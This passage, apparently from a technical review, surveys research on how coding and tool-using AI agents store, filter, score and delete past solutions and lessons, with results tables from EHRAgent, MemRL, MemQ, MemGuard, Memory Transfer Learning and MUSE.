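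Accuracy was lowest when the example's similarity to the test question was below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It generally rose to a peak between 0.7 and 0.8, dipped slightly between 0.8 and 0.9, and rose again above 0.9. Lee and colleagues suggest that the dip occurs because very similar examples lack variety. But accuracy should then have fallen further above 0.9, so the dip may be due to chance.

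The overall rise in accuracy with similarity is also weaker evidence than it looks. Simple questions are easier to answer and easier to imitate closely, so accuracy and similarity would rise together even if similarity had no effect. Lee and colleagues report a correlation of 0.82 between the two, but it comes from 11 settings of one filter, and stricter settings also remove more of the faulty examples, which could itself raise accuracy.

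They then varied the filter's criteria. Scoring the examples by meaning alone gave 82.8%, by structure alone 83.1%, and by the quality of the reasoning alone 83.7%. Using all three together gave 87.9%. GPT-4o had been instructed to keep the test question's structure in every example it wrote, so a structural filter had less to do than it would when searching a store. This may explain why structure beat meaning by only about three questions, despite the evidence for structure from the other studies.

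### When the nearest example follows different logic

A poorly matched example can be worse than none. *Integrating Reasoning and Generalization in Text-to-SQL via Self-Enhanced Fine-Tuning* (Lyu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes CoTE-SQL, a system built around a Llama-3.1-8B model fine-tuned partly on its own correct solutions. The system finds examples with BM25, a standard search method that ranks texts by the words they share with the request and gives rare words more weight. It performed worse with one example than with none.

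To find out why, Lyu and colleagues looked at 100 cases with a single example. In about 70 of them, the example was worded like the new question but used different SQL logic, as with the two questions about singers. They concluded that the model was copying an irrelevant pattern. They do not say how many of the 70 answers were wrong, so the explanation is plausible but not proved. An embedding search might find better matches than BM25 because it can recognise synonyms, but it would still have trouble with a word like "each", which changes the query much more than the topic.

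In the same study, the effect of examples depended heavily on the model. With DAIL-SQL, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on Spider rose from 56.0% to 74.8%. Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size, already scored 75.3% without examples and fell to 72.4% with DAIL-SQL. On Bird, a harder collection with larger databases, Qwen fell from 45.4% to 39.9%. Other parts of the prompt may have changed too, so the examples may not be the only cause.

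All this applies to stores whose examples come from other databases. If a hospital asks every question of the same database, the stored query for a similarly worded question may contain the right tables and joins, and masking would hide the words needed to find it. EHRAgent's search compares unmasked wording and seems to have worked well on such a database. A real service may therefore need to search for examples that match in both subject and structure.

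### How many examples?

CoTE-SQL did best with three examples. Lyu and colleagues argue that one or two may miss the structure of the required query, while too many distract the model. Their count of mismatches illustrates the first point. If each example independently has a 30% chance of following the right logic, at least one of three will do so 1 − 0.7³ = 66% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because examples that resemble the same question tend to resemble one another.

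Larger models were less sensitive to the number of examples. With DAIL-SQL, GPT-4 gained 7.9 points from the first example and 2.2 from the next four combined. When Liu, Tan and colleagues varied the number from one to nine with Llama 3 70B, average accuracy on Spider and two reworded versions of it stayed between 76.8% and 77.4%. They chose seven, though differences this small hardly justify the longer prompt. Mai and colleagues saw accuracy rise and then level off, and chose eight.

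In *SelECT-SQL*, Shen and Kejriwal (2024) gave GPT-3.5 either one or three examples, and accuracy averaged 2.2 points higher with one, though the difference depended on how the examples were chosen. When GPT-3.5 picked its own examples from a varied list, accuracy fell from 73.1% with one to 70.2% with three. When examples were chosen by question similarity, it rose from 71.6% to 72.0%, almost the same as the 72.1% the model scored with no examples. Gao and colleagues had found that the same model usually did better with three well-chosen examples than with one, so even for a single model, no one number of examples suits every prompt.

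*Rethinking Text-to-SQL* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives a further hint from a longer task, although it did not test retrieval. Models talked with a simulated user and looked up or changed records in a database, for example to exchange a baseball bat. A task counted as solved if the database ended up in the right state. The researchers wrote the examples by hand and put the same ones in every prompt. With three examples, GPT-4o's average success rate on three databases rose from 62.60% to 64.68%, and Qwen2.5-72B's rose from 63.39% to 65.52%.

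In Sun and colleagues' figures, the improvement does not level off after two examples, although they say it does. For GPT-4o, the first example added 0.7 points, the second 0.5 and the third 0.9. They stopped at three, so the test cannot show how many fixed examples would have been enough. It also cannot show whether examples chosen for each conversation would have done better.

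## What happens when stored solutions are wrong or misleading?

When a stored solution is wrong, models tend to copy the mistake into new programs. If the system stores those programs too, the mistake spreads, and the agent can end up less accurate than if it had stored none of them. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found this with a version of EHRAgent, the hospital-records system. It answered 16.89% of questions correctly with a fixed set of starting examples, 13.04% when it also stored every program it wrote, and 38.86% when it added only programs that gave the right answer.

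### Four rules for what to store

Xiong and colleagues tested three agents, mostly with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

- EHRAgent wrote code to answer 2,392 questions about the MIMIC-III database, with four retrieved examples for each.
- AgentDriver planned a self-driving car's path for the next three seconds in 2,000 traffic scenes, with one retrieved example. A path succeeded if it was less than 2.5 metres from the reference path on average.
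- A network-security agent read measurements of traffic from internet-connected devices and named the type of attack, with three retrieved examples. It had 1,200 cases.

Only EHRAgent writes code, but the other two show whether the same problems arise outside code generation. The table compares four admission filters, the rules for which finished solutions enter the store. It gives success rates in percent, with the final number of stored records in brackets.

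| Admission filter | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.89 (100) | 40.53 (180) | 60.25 (100) |
| Add everything | 13.04 (2,411) | 32.48 (2,125) | 60.00 (1,300) |
| Add what a model accepts | 31.35 (1,881) | 37.03 (1,161) | 60.67 (1,083) |
| Add what matches the answer key | 38.86 (1,012) | 50.94 (1,178) | 63.33 (860) |

Xiong and colleagues call the last filter "human evaluation", but they simulated a careful human by comparing each output with the reference answer. The results in that row therefore show what a system could achieve if users noticed and reported every wrong answer.

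The model's judgement was much less reliable. For hospital records, the only check was whether the agent had written the closing word it uses to mark a task complete. This filter added 1,781 solutions, but the agent answered only about 750 questions correctly, so at least 58% of the added solutions were wrong. EcoAssistant's GPT-4 judge was far more reliable, though 15% to 34% of the answers it accepted were still wrong.

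Even so, this poor filter nearly doubled the success rate on hospital records. Without any filter, about 87% of the added examples were wrong, so the filter removed many bad ones. It probably caught programs that never ran properly, since an agent seldom declares a task complete while it still has an error message to fix. On driving, however, the model-judged store did worse than the fixed one. On network attacks, the differences between filters are small and may be due to chance.

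The hospital figures are much lower than the 58.97% that Shi and colleagues originally reported for EHRAgent with the store. The main reason is probably that they used GPT-4, a stronger model. They also had fewer questions and searched by edit distance instead of embedding. They stored only correct solutions, so their set-up corresponds to the last row of the table.

### Experience following

Xiong and colleagues attribute these results to what they call experience following. The more a retrieved request resembles the new one, the more the model's output resembles the stored output. For EHRAgent, they measured similarity between requests with embeddings and between programs with a plagiarism detector for Python code. As the stores grew, the search found requests closer to the new ones, and the new programs became more like the stored ones. The stronger models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 showed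 the same pattern on the driving task.

This correlation does not prove that the models copied their examples, because similar requests usually need similar code, and a model that ignored its examples would also write similar programs. Xiong and colleagues got better evidence in their study of how errors spread by changing the stored outputs while keeping the requests the same.

### How an error spreads

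Suppose a hospital's store starts without any wrong programs.

1. A clinician asks how many patients received aspirin last year. The model's program counts the rows in the prescriptions table, so a patient with three prescriptions counts three times.
2. The program runs and returns a plausible number. The judge accepts it, and the system stores it.
3. Another clinician asks the same about heparin. The search finds the aspirin request, and the model changes the name of the drug but keeps the method of counting. The system stores a second wrong program.
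4. A question about insulin now retrieves both programs. A model that might have counted patients correctly by itself sees two examples that count rows, and follows them.

Xiong and colleagues call this error propagation. To measure it, they had AgentDriver retrieve the same past scenes but replaced its stored paths with the reference paths. Under every filter, the agent immediately did better with the corrected examples. The gap then widened for the agent that stored everything and for the one that used the model judge, as their own errors accumulated.

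With the answer-key filter, the gap narrowed instead. After about 2,000 scenes, the agent did slightly better with its own stored paths than with the reference paths, although the filter accepted paths with an average error of up to 2.5 metres. Perhaps the model could imitate its own solutions more easily than a path from a recorded drive.

Errors in stored examples also do harm when an agent saves nothing new. Xiong and colleagues added random errors to the 180 stored paths AgentDriver started with and let it add no others. The agent's success rate fell quickly within the first 500 scenes.

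Another comparison suggests that storing more records does little good in itself. With corrected paths, the agent that had stored everything did about as well as the one with the model judge, although it had about a thousand more records, roughly twice as many.

### Correct records that guide badly

A stored program can be right for its own request and still be a bad example for the next one. For example, the two questions about singers have similar wording but different queries. Xiong and colleagues call the use of such records "misaligned experience replay".

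They found these records by tracking what happened after each retrieval. One of their deletion rules removes a record if the agent often fails when given it as an example. The search had rated the deleted records about as similar to the new requests as the records that stayed, but the agent's outputs resembled the deleted records much less than the ones that stayed.

Some of the deleted records may still have been good examples. When the agent fails, its program will often differ from a correct stored one simply because it is wrong. A record may also have a poor history because its topic is hard. If the agent usually fails on questions about a certain lab test, the rule may delete the only correct programs for that test.

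### Which records should a system delete?

Xiong and colleagues tested two deletion rules, separately and together. Let *f*(*t*) be the number of times the search has retrieved a record by the time of request *t*. The first rule removes rarely used records. It deletes a record if

*f*(*t*) − *f*(*t*′) ≤ α

where *t*′ is an earlier request. For hospital records, the system checked every 200 requests with α = 0, so it deleted any record that the search had not retrieved since the last check. Taken literally, the rule would also delete a correct program stored just before a check, since the search has had no chance to retrieve it.

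The second rule uses the average outcome after retrieval. It deletes a record if

*f*(*t*) > *n* and (Φ₁ + Φ₂ + … + Φ_f) / *f*(*t*) ≤ β

where each Φ is the judge's score for one of the *f*(*t*) requests that had the record as an example. For hospital records with the answer key, *n* was 5 and β was 0.7. If the search had retrieved a program for ten questions and the agent had answered six of them correctly, the average would be 0.6 and the system would delete the program. This is a demanding standard for an agent that answers only about 40% of questions correctly. A record survives it only if it has seldom been in use or if the agent does unusually well with it.

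The paper defines the combined rule as the product of the two conditions, which would delete a record only if both apply. But the combined rule left fewer records than either rule alone, so the system evidently deleted a record if either condition applied.

The table gives success rates in percent, with the final number of records in brackets. The same judge controlled both admission and deletion.

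| Judge | Deletion rule | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | None | 38.89 (1,012) | 50.94 (1,178) | 63.33 (860) |
| Answer key | Rarely used | 39.04 (302) | 50.94 (467) | 61.83 (148) |
| Answer key | Poor outcomes | 42.65 (784) | 51.81 (846) | 67.67 (755) |
| Answer key | Combined | 42.88 (248) | 49.81 (323) | 63.50 (82) |
| Model | None | 31.35 (1,881) | 37.04 (1,161) | 60.67 (1,083) |
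| Model | Rarely used | 30.30 (379) | 36.39 (426) | 59.58 (163) |
| Model | Poor outcomes | 32.04 (1,818) | 34.02 (1,019) | 53.08 (1,115) |
| Model | Combined | 29.52 (377) | 35.63 (372) | 53.83 (160) |

With the answer key, the combined rule raised the agent's accuracy on questions about hospital records to 42.88% with 248 stored records, compared with 38.89% with 1,012 stored records and no deletion. (The paper gives the accuracy without deletion as 38.86% elsewhere.) Most of the improvement in accuracy came from deleting stored records with poor outcomes, and most of the reduction in size came from deleting rarely used ones.

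With either judge, deleting rarely used records cut the stores by 60% to 85% and never lowered the success rate by more than 1.5 points. The rule does not depend on judgments of the answers, so a weak judge's mistakes cannot distort it.

Deleting records with poor outcomes was risky with the model judge. On network attacks, it lowered the success rate from 60.67% to 53.08%, well below the 60.25% that the agent achieved with its fixed starting records. The sizes of the stores show that the judge accepted 983 of 1,200 answers without deletion and must have accepted at least 1,015 with it, although fewer were correct. This suggests that the judge often accepted wrong answers, so the rule kept the records that led to them.

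### Changing requests and small stores

Stored examples may become less useful when users' requests change. To simulate this, Xiong and colleagues sorted the hospital questions and driving scenes into three groups by similarity and gave the agents one group at a time. The agents generally did almost as well as they had with mixed requests. For hospital questions, the combined rule did better than deleting records based on outcomes alone, perhaps because it also removed records that the search no longer retrieved.

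Changes in the software, which this experiment did not cover, may cause more trouble than changes in the questions. If a data service renames a parameter, every stored program that uses the old name stops working. Those programs still match new requests just as closely, so the search keeps retrieving them.

Xiong and colleagues also limited EHRAgent's store to 100 records. After each question, the system first deleted rarely used records. If the store was still too large, it removed the record with the lowest average outcome. The agent did much better than with its original 100 records, so replacing examples helped even without storing more of them. On the driving task, raising the limit brought smaller and smaller gains as the store grew.

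### Can an error return after deletion?

Deleting the aspirin program in the earlier example would leave the same mistake in the heparin program. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a less direct version of this problem in agents that write general lessons from their experience. A faulty lesson leads to faulty actions, which the system records. When the agent later writes new lessons from those records, it may write the same faulty lesson again, even if someone has deleted the original.

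One remedy is to keep the records of what happened but discard each lesson after a single use. On household chores in ALFWorld, this raised the success rate of Llama-4-Scout, an open model from Meta, from 26.7% to 54.7%. The rate for Qwen3-Coder-Next, which is much better at these chores, rose from 92.7% to 96.0%. Both models also improved on a simulated shopping site, by 12 and 7 points.

Discarding a lesson also stops the agent from reusing it directly, so these gains do not prove that errors were spreading from old lessons to new ones. When the researchers traced the ancestry of stored lessons, they found that in most settings, lessons with a suspect ancestor were more likely to be suspect themselves. They present this as an association, not proof of cause.

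### Judging without an answer key

The best results from Xiong and colleagues depend on an answer key for every request, which a real service rarely has. *MemGuard* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tries to make better use of a model judge. The judge is given only information available to the agent, such as error messages and the output of public tests. It scores each attempt from 1 to 5 on whether the agent completed the task, whether the evidence supports its answer, whether its actions ran properly, and whether the method would work on other tasks.

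The system uses the probability that the judge assigns to each score, so it can distinguish a 4 given with high probability from one given with low probability. It rescales each score *v* to between 0 and 1 using (*v* − 1)/4, then takes the probability-weighted average. If the judge gives a 60% probability to a 5, 30% to a 4 and 10% to a 3, the result is 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.875. When the average over the four questions is near the borderline or the four scores disagree, the judge evaluates the record twice more, focusing once on the evidence and once on the risks. A record becomes available for normal use only if its score is at least 0.70 and the judge's confidence is at least 0.60. The system can keep a failed attempt as a warning.

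MemGuard also stores the verdict with the record. Doubtful records rank lower in later searches, and the system can compare verdicts when two records conflict. A control version that used the judge only once, at admission, usually beat ReasoningBank, an earlier system that stores strategies from successes and failures. The full system did better than this control with all four models and on all four sets of tasks. It beat ReasoningBank by 2.4 to 3.5 points on command-line and software-repair tasks, and by up to 7.9 points on web tasks. MemGuard stores short hints instead of whole programs, and it also merges duplicates and archives old records, so the gain does not come from the stored verdicts alone.

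### Learning which records help

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemRL*, start from the same observation about similarity, that a close match may be a poor guide. Their system gives every record a usefulness score *Q*, which begins at 0 and changes each time the record is in a prompt. The update is

*Q*_new = *Q*_old + α (*r* − *Q*_old)

where *r* is the outcome of the task and α is 0.3. Suppose *r* is 1 for a success and −1 for a failure. After one success, the record's score is 0.3, and after a second it is 0.51. A failure then brings it down to 0.51 + 0.3 × (−1 − 0.51) = 0.057. Recent outcomes count most, so a program that stops working soon loses its good score.

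Retrieval has two stages. For a coding task, the system first finds up to ten records whose similarity to the request is above a minimum, which EcoAssistant does not set. If there are none, the model works without examples. The system then ranks the candidates by

score = (1 − λ) × similarity + λ × *Q*

and puts the best five into the prompt. It first rescales both quantities so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With λ = 0.5, the value the researchers chose, a record with a similarity of 1.0 and a usefulness of −1.0 scores 0. A less similar record, with 0.2 and 0.6, scores 0.4 and ranks higher.

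The researchers tested MemRL on BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks that use many software libraries, and on tasks that involve operating a Linux computer or a database. In one test, the agents worked through the same tasks ten times. In the other, the researchers filled the store using 70% of the tasks and then tested the agents on the remaining 30%. MemP, one of the rival systems, also stores summarised records but does not learn usefulness scores. The table gives success rates in percent, using the tenth round for the repeated tasks.

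| Tasks | Model | No examples | Similarity search | MemP | MemRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, repeated | GPT-4o | 48.5 | 47.5 | 57.8 | 59.5 |
| Python, new | GPT-4o | 48.5 | 47.9 | 49.4 | 50.8 |
| Linux, repeated | GPT-4o-mini | 67.4 | 69.0 | 73.6 | 78.8 |
| Linux, new | GPT-4o-mini | 67.3 | 71.3 | 72.0 | 74.6 |
| Database, repeated | GPT-4o-mini | 86.0 | 91.4 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| Database, new | GPT-4o-mini | 84.1 | 92.0 | 92.8 | 94.2 |

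MemRL did best or tied for best in every row, but its advantage was much smaller on new tasks. On Python, it beat ordinary similarity search by 12 points when the tasks repeated and by 3 when they were new. When tasks repeat, an agent can find its own earlier solution to the same problem, which few users of a real service would need. The comparison with MemP is the best guide to the value of the learned scores, and on new tasks MemRL beat MemP by only 1 to 3 points. There were about 340 new Python tasks and 150 of each other kind, so this gain amounts to a handful of tasks.

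Tasks that used the lowest-scoring records succeeded 21.5% of the time, compared with 88.1% for tasks that used the highest-scoring ones. Part of this gap is expected, because a record that the search retrieves mainly for easy tasks will get a high score whether or not it helps.

About 12% of the highest-scoring records came from failed attempts. In one, the agent tried to change a server's settings with a find-and-replace command that missed the disabled lines in the file. The system stored an explanation of the mistake, and the agent succeeded on all 19 later tasks that used it. A filter that rejects every failure would have excluded this record. The record was useful because it explained the mistake, whereas storing the failed command as a solution would probably have done harm.

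A later test was less favourable to MemRL. *MemQ* (Liao, Shi and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes several of MemRL's developers, tested Google's small Gemma-4-E4B-it model on new programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The model solved 44.76% without examples, 50.48% with similarity search and 45.71% with MemRL. These percentages fit a test of 105 problems, which would mean MemRL solved about five fewer than similarity search. When the problems repeated, MemRL solved 58.93% and similarity search 51.96%. Across all five kinds of coding and tool-using tasks, MemRL averaged 53.18% on new tasks, compared with 51.43% for similarity search. Learned scores may therefore suit a service whose users often repeat requests better than one with varied requests.

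Liao and colleagues think MemRL updates too few scores after each result, because it changes those of the records in the current prompt but not those of the older records that helped to produce them. Their own system, MemQ, tracks which records helped to produce each new one. When a task succeeds or fails, it also adjusts the scores of the ancestors of the records in use, by a smaller amount for each generation back. In the hospital example, a wrong answer about insulin would lower the score of the heparin program and, to a lesser extent, that of the aspirin program where the mistake began. MemQ solved 51.43% of the new LiveCodeBench problems, one more problem than similarity search, and averaged 56.17% across the five kinds of task.

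Neither system can correct for false feedback. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a judge wrongly reports success, a faulty record can get a high score and its mistake can spread quickly to later tasks. MemRL also gives the same credit to every record in the prompt, so a useless record can get a good score when it appears beside a useful one. Outsiders can also plant harmful records. An operator who finds one can delete it without losing the rest of the store, but any programs copied from it will remain.

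## Is it better to store code or general lessons?

Stored code is most useful when a new request needs nearly the same program. When the stored tasks differ in kind from the new one, a short general lesson, such as a reminder to test code before submitting it, seems to help slightly more. The main evidence on lessons comes from *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026), in which Kim, Kang and colleagues gave coding agents records from kinds of programming that differed from their current task.

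### One task recorded in four ways

Kim and colleagues compared four forms of record that earlier systems had used separately. The request for Microsoft's opening price might look like this in each form (the content is illustrative):

```
TRAJECTORY: the task, then every command and its output
  Task     What was Microsoft's opening price for January 2023?
  Command  print(months["2023-01-01"]["1. open"])
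  Output   KeyError: '2023-01-01'
  Command  print(list(months))
  Output   [..., '2023-02-28', '2023-01-31', ...]
  Command  day = next(d for d in months if d.startswith("2023-01"))
           print(months[day]["1. open"])
  Output   (the price)

WORKFLOW: a goal and the commands worth reusing
  Goal     Get a share's opening price for a given month.
  Step 1   day = next(d for d in months if d.startswith("2023-01"))
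  Step 2   print(months[day]["1. open"])

The task was to find a monthly share price from Alpha Vantage. The first program failed because the data had no entry for 1 January. Listing the dates showed one entry per month, and matching the month instead of the day gave the price.

INSIGHT: a lesson with the details removed
  Check which entries exist before looking one up. If a lookup
  fails, list what is there and match on the part you know.
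```

The workflow is useful only for share prices, while the insight could also help with a hospital database or a settings file. A language model writes the workflow, summary and insight from the full record of the attempt. Kim and colleagues told it to leave specific files and details out of the insights.

Of the four forms, EcoAssistant's query–code pair is closest to the workflow because it omits the failed attempts, but it differs by keeping the original request and the whole program.

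### Tests on six kinds of programming

GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, first attempted tasks from six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). It also judged whether each attempt had succeeded and wrote the records. The store included records of failed attempts too, since an insight from one might warn against a mistake.

For each new task, the system retrieved the three records with the highest cosine similarity and put them into the prompt before the agent started. The store never contained records from the benchmark being tested, so an agent fixing a software bug could see lessons from programming contests but none from other bug fixes in the same benchmark.

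The table gives the percentage of tasks that GPT-5-mini solved in at least one of three attempts, by each benchmark's own scoring.

| Benchmark | Tasks | No records | Trajectories | Workflows | Summaries | Insights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v6 (contest problems) | 100 | 91.0 | 94.0 | 92.0 | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| Aider Polyglot (exercises in several languages) | 100 | 47.0 | 49.0 | 47.0 | 46.0 | 47.0 |
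| SWE-bench Verified (bugs in real software) | 100 | 73.0 | 77.0 | 77.0 | 76.0 | 77.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) | 89 | 31.5 | 27.0 | 34.8 | 37.1 | 36.0 |
| ReplicationBench (astrophysics results) | 90 | 11.1 | 12.2 | 11.1 | 13.3 | 18.9 |
| MLGym-Bench (machine learning) | 12 | 66.7 | 58.3 | 58.3 | 66.7 | 75.0 |
| Average | 491 | 52.3 | 53.4 | 53.8 | 54.6 | 56.0 |

Insights had the highest average and never lowered a score. Trajectories helped on four benchmarks but lowered the score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 31.5% to 27.0%, a loss of four tasks.

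Kim and colleagues tested two larger open models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-Coder-480B, with insights only. The next table shows their scores without records and with insights.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V3.2 | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 93.0 → 94.0 | 80.0 → 81.0 |
| Aider Polyglot | 59.0 → 58.0 | 46.0 → 48.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 53.0 → 59.0 | 59.0 → 62.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 33.7 → 39.3 | 29.2 → 32.6 |
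| ReplicationBench | 26.7 → 27.8 | 21.1 → 21.1 |
| MLGym-Bench | 58.3 → 66.7 | 58.3 → 58.3 |
| Average | 54.2 → 56.8 | 48.3 → 50.1 |

### How strong is the evidence?

The gains amount to only a few tasks. Kim and colleagues randomly sampled 100 tasks from each benchmark that had more than 100. For the smaller benchmarks, the scores fit the task counts in the *Registry* of Harbor, the evaluation platform they used: 12 for MLGym-Bench, 90 for ReplicationBench and 89 for Terminal-Bench 2. The original MLGym-Bench has 13 machine-learning tasks, according to *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), and the original ReplicationBench has 111 astrophysics tasks, according to *ReplicationBench* (2025).

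MLGym-Bench has only 12 tasks, so the 8.3-point gain there is one task. Over all 491 tasks, GPT-5-mini solved 257 without records, 262 with trajectories, 264 with workflows, 268 with summaries and 275 with insights. Seven of the 18 additional tasks solved with insights were on ReplicationBench. If every benchmark counted equally, rather than every task, trajectories would score 52.9%, slightly below the 53.4% for no records.

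Coding agents' results also vary from run to run. In *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026), a small Gemma 4 model attempted the same coding tasks twice under identical conditions, and the outcome changed on 19% of them. If the same share of Kim and colleagues' 491 tasks changed at random, about 93 would, and two runs would typically differ by √93, or about ten tasks. The gain of 18 tasks from insights is nearly twice that, but the gain of five from trajectories and the gap of seven between summaries and insights are well within it. This comparison is rough, because the model was different and the best of three attempts may vary less than a single attempt. DeepSeek and Qwen3-Coder also gained 13 and 9 tasks with insights, so the overall benefit is less likely to be due to luck.

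Counting a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds also favours methods that produce varied attempts. A user normally wants one answer and may not know which of three is right. On single attempts, GPT-5-mini averaged 43.5% with no records, 43.8% with trajectories, 44.9% with workflows, 45.1% with summaries and 45.4% with insights. The order is the same as with three attempts, but the gain from insights shrinks from 3.7 points to 1.9, and more than half of that 1.9 comes from ReplicationBench. On SWE-bench Verified, trajectories raised the score by four points when any of three attempts counted, but lowered it by 1.3 points on single attempts.

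The comparison between forms is not entirely fair to trajectories either. GPT-5-mini failed on more than half of its single attempts, so most of the stored trajectories probably ended in failure. A summary or insight explains what went wrong, but a trajectory in this study contains only the task, the commands and their outputs. An agent might copy a failed method without knowing it had failed, much as the hospital agent copied wrong programs.

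The search method also differed between forms. For trajectories, the search compared the new task with the stored tasks. For the other forms, the model first wrote a plan of four or five sentences, and the search looked for records similar to the plan. Some of the differences between forms may therefore come from the search method.

### What carries over from one kind of task to another?

Kim and colleagues attribute the benefit mainly to working habits. They had GPT-5 classify how insights had helped on the tasks that GPT-5-mini solved only with them. Specific algorithms accounted for 5.5% of the benefit. The other categories included making small edits and testing each one, following the required output format, and coping with missing software packages.

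In one case, the agent had to fix a bug in Django, a framework for building websites. Without records, it edited one file and failed. When given a lesson from a programming contest, to write short tests that check a fix, it edited a different file and succeeded. The lesson may have led the agent to work more carefully, but it contained nothing about which file to change, so the success could also have been luck.

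*Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger reason to doubt this account. The researchers altered the records that agents received and measured whether their performance changed. They tested 13 models on household chores, websites, mathematics and factual questions, but not on writing software. Replacing trajectories with irrelevant ones usually hurt performance badly, while corrupting the lessons or replacing them with irrelevant text usually made little difference.

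This held even when lessons were the only records available. On web tasks, removing the lessons lowered the success rate, but replacing them with meaningless characters barely lowered it. Kim and colleagues did not test irrelevant insights, so they can't rule out that some of their gain came from extra text in the prompt.

Records may also stop helping when the new task is too different from the old ones. In *Memory Transplants for LLM Agents*, records from programming problems helped two small models only a little on mathematics problems. This is consistent with the idea that the useful content is mostly about how to work in a programming environment.

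### When records from other tasks do harm

Kim and colleagues also looked at tasks that the agent solved without records but failed with them. They found three main causes.

- **Misleading resemblance.** A record looks relevant but leads the agent to wrong assumptions. One C++ exercise asked for a person's age on different planets. The agent retrieved a workflow for writing a complete file in another language, R, and followed it by overwriting the existing C++ files without checking their structure.
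- **False confidence from checks.** The agent runs a few superficial tests of its own, sees them pass, and misses a requirement.
- **Good advice in the wrong place.** The agent follows a familiar routine even where the task calls for something else.

Insights can cause harm too. One insight was to check that all the necessary files existed before starting an expensive experiment. An agent that was supposed to train a program to navigate a maze used this as a reason to do only a short trial run.

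Having a language model refine the retrieved records worked less well than plain similarity search. In one test, a model chose the best three of 20 retrieved records. In another, a model rewrote the retrieved records to suit the new task. On three of the benchmarks, GPT-5-mini averaged 59.8% with the first method and 60.8% with the second, compared with 63.0% with plain similarity search and 58.4% with no records. Kim and colleagues suggest that it is hard to predict at the start of a long task which advice the agent will need.

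### Larger stores and records from other models

The average score rose as Kim and colleagues increased the store from a quarter of its full size to the whole. Drawing records from more kinds of task also generally helped. They report the best result with nine kinds, although they describe only six benchmarks. But insights from a store of 431 records averaged 63.0% on the same three benchmarks, compared with 61.3% for Agent KB, an earlier system with 5,899 records drawn largely from general reasoning tasks.

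Insights written by one model also helped another, but less reliably. The figures below are average single-attempt success rates on these three benchmarks.

| Model doing the task | No records | Another model's insights | Its own insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 51.5 | 51.8 (DeepSeek), 52.8 (Qwen3-Coder) | 54.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 48.6 | 50.1 (GPT-5-mini) | 51.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 40.2 | 41.3 (GPT-5-mini) | 41.3 |

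These gains are much smaller than those from sharing solutions to similar tasks. On AppWorld, for example, Claude's stored solutions roughly doubled GPT-4.1-mini's success rate.

### Does this contradict the case for storing code?

Kim and colleagues removed the records that would make stored code most useful, so their results mostly don't settle whether it is better to store code or general lessons. The details in a program for Apple's share price help with a request about Microsoft, but not with fixing a bug in Django. The gains from stored code can be large when the tasks are similar, as in house searches, where a new program shared most of its calls with a stored one.

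Kim and colleagues' own mathematical model makes the same point. They divide a record's embedding into a general part *g* and a task-specific part *s*. For a new task with embedding *e*, they take the record's usefulness to be proportional to

*e* · *g* − *e* · *s*

where the dot means the dot product. The minus sign expresses an assumption that details from another kind of task only get in the way. It follows that more general records are more useful, but this is almost built into the formula. For a request of the same type, the details should help, and the minus would become a plus. Suppose an insight has *e* · *g* = 0.6 and *e* · *s* = 0.1, and a stored program has 0.2 and 0.6. The insight wins on a different kind of task, by 0.5 to −0.4, and the program wins on a similar one, by 0.8 to 0.7.

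Their direct test of generality found only a small effect. Average success on three benchmarks was 52.3% with the most task-specific 30% of insights and 53.4% with the most general 30%, a difference of about nine successes in 870 attempts.

Some results favour lessons even within one benchmark. In *ReasoningBank* (2025), lessons from SWE-bench Verified tasks raised the success rate on later tasks there from 34.2% to 38.8% with one model and from 54.0% to 57.4% with another. With trajectories instead of lessons, the rates were 35.4% and 53.4%. The project page for *Memory Transfer Learning* also reports that records from other benchmarks beat records from the same benchmark in all four forms.

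But two tasks from one benchmark may have little code in common. For example, one Django bug can be in the code that queries a database and another in the code that displays a form. A store limited to one benchmark is also smaller. So these comparisons are very different from reusing a program that looks up Apple's stock price to look up Microsoft's.

In *MUSE*, Jin, Lian and colleagues (2026) make a wider comparison on four scientific benchmarks. They used about 30% of the tasks in each benchmark to build a store and tested on the rest, with GLM-5.3-flash as the model throughout. One rival system retrieved whole past attempts, and another retrieved five short strategies in the style of ReasoningBank. The table gives the percentage of correct solutions for each system, including their own, MUSE. Kernels are small programs that run on graphics processors.

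| Benchmark | Test tasks | No records | Whole attempts | Short strategies | MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDEAgent-Bench (solving equations) | 451 | 44.8 | 72.3 | 63.6 | 92.2 |
| KernelBenchX (kernels) | 122 | 57.4 | 53.3 | 59.8 | 79.5 |
| KernelGenBench-MS (kernels) | 140 | 44.3 | 57.9 | 47.9 | 66.4 |
| SWE-bench Science (scientific software) | 84 | 29.8 | 28.6 | 31.0 | 40.5 |

Whole attempts beat short strategies by about 39 tasks on equations and 14 on KernelGenBench-MS, but lost by about eight on KernelBenchX and two on SWE-bench Science. Equation solvers probably share much of their code, which would explain the largest difference, but the opposite results on the two kernel benchmarks show that the type of task alone does not determine which works better. None of these studies compared query–code pairs with general lessons on simple requests to a data service, where stored code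 should have the greatest advantage.

### Keeping lessons together with their code

Storing only code or only general lessons has weaknesses. *VibeMemBench* (2026) tested retrieval from a software project's own history and traced 69% of 231 harmful retrievals to the form of the record. Raw transcripts buried the useful fix, and extracted facts made it too general. MUSE tries to avoid both problems by storing each lesson with the original task, the submitted code and the evaluation results.

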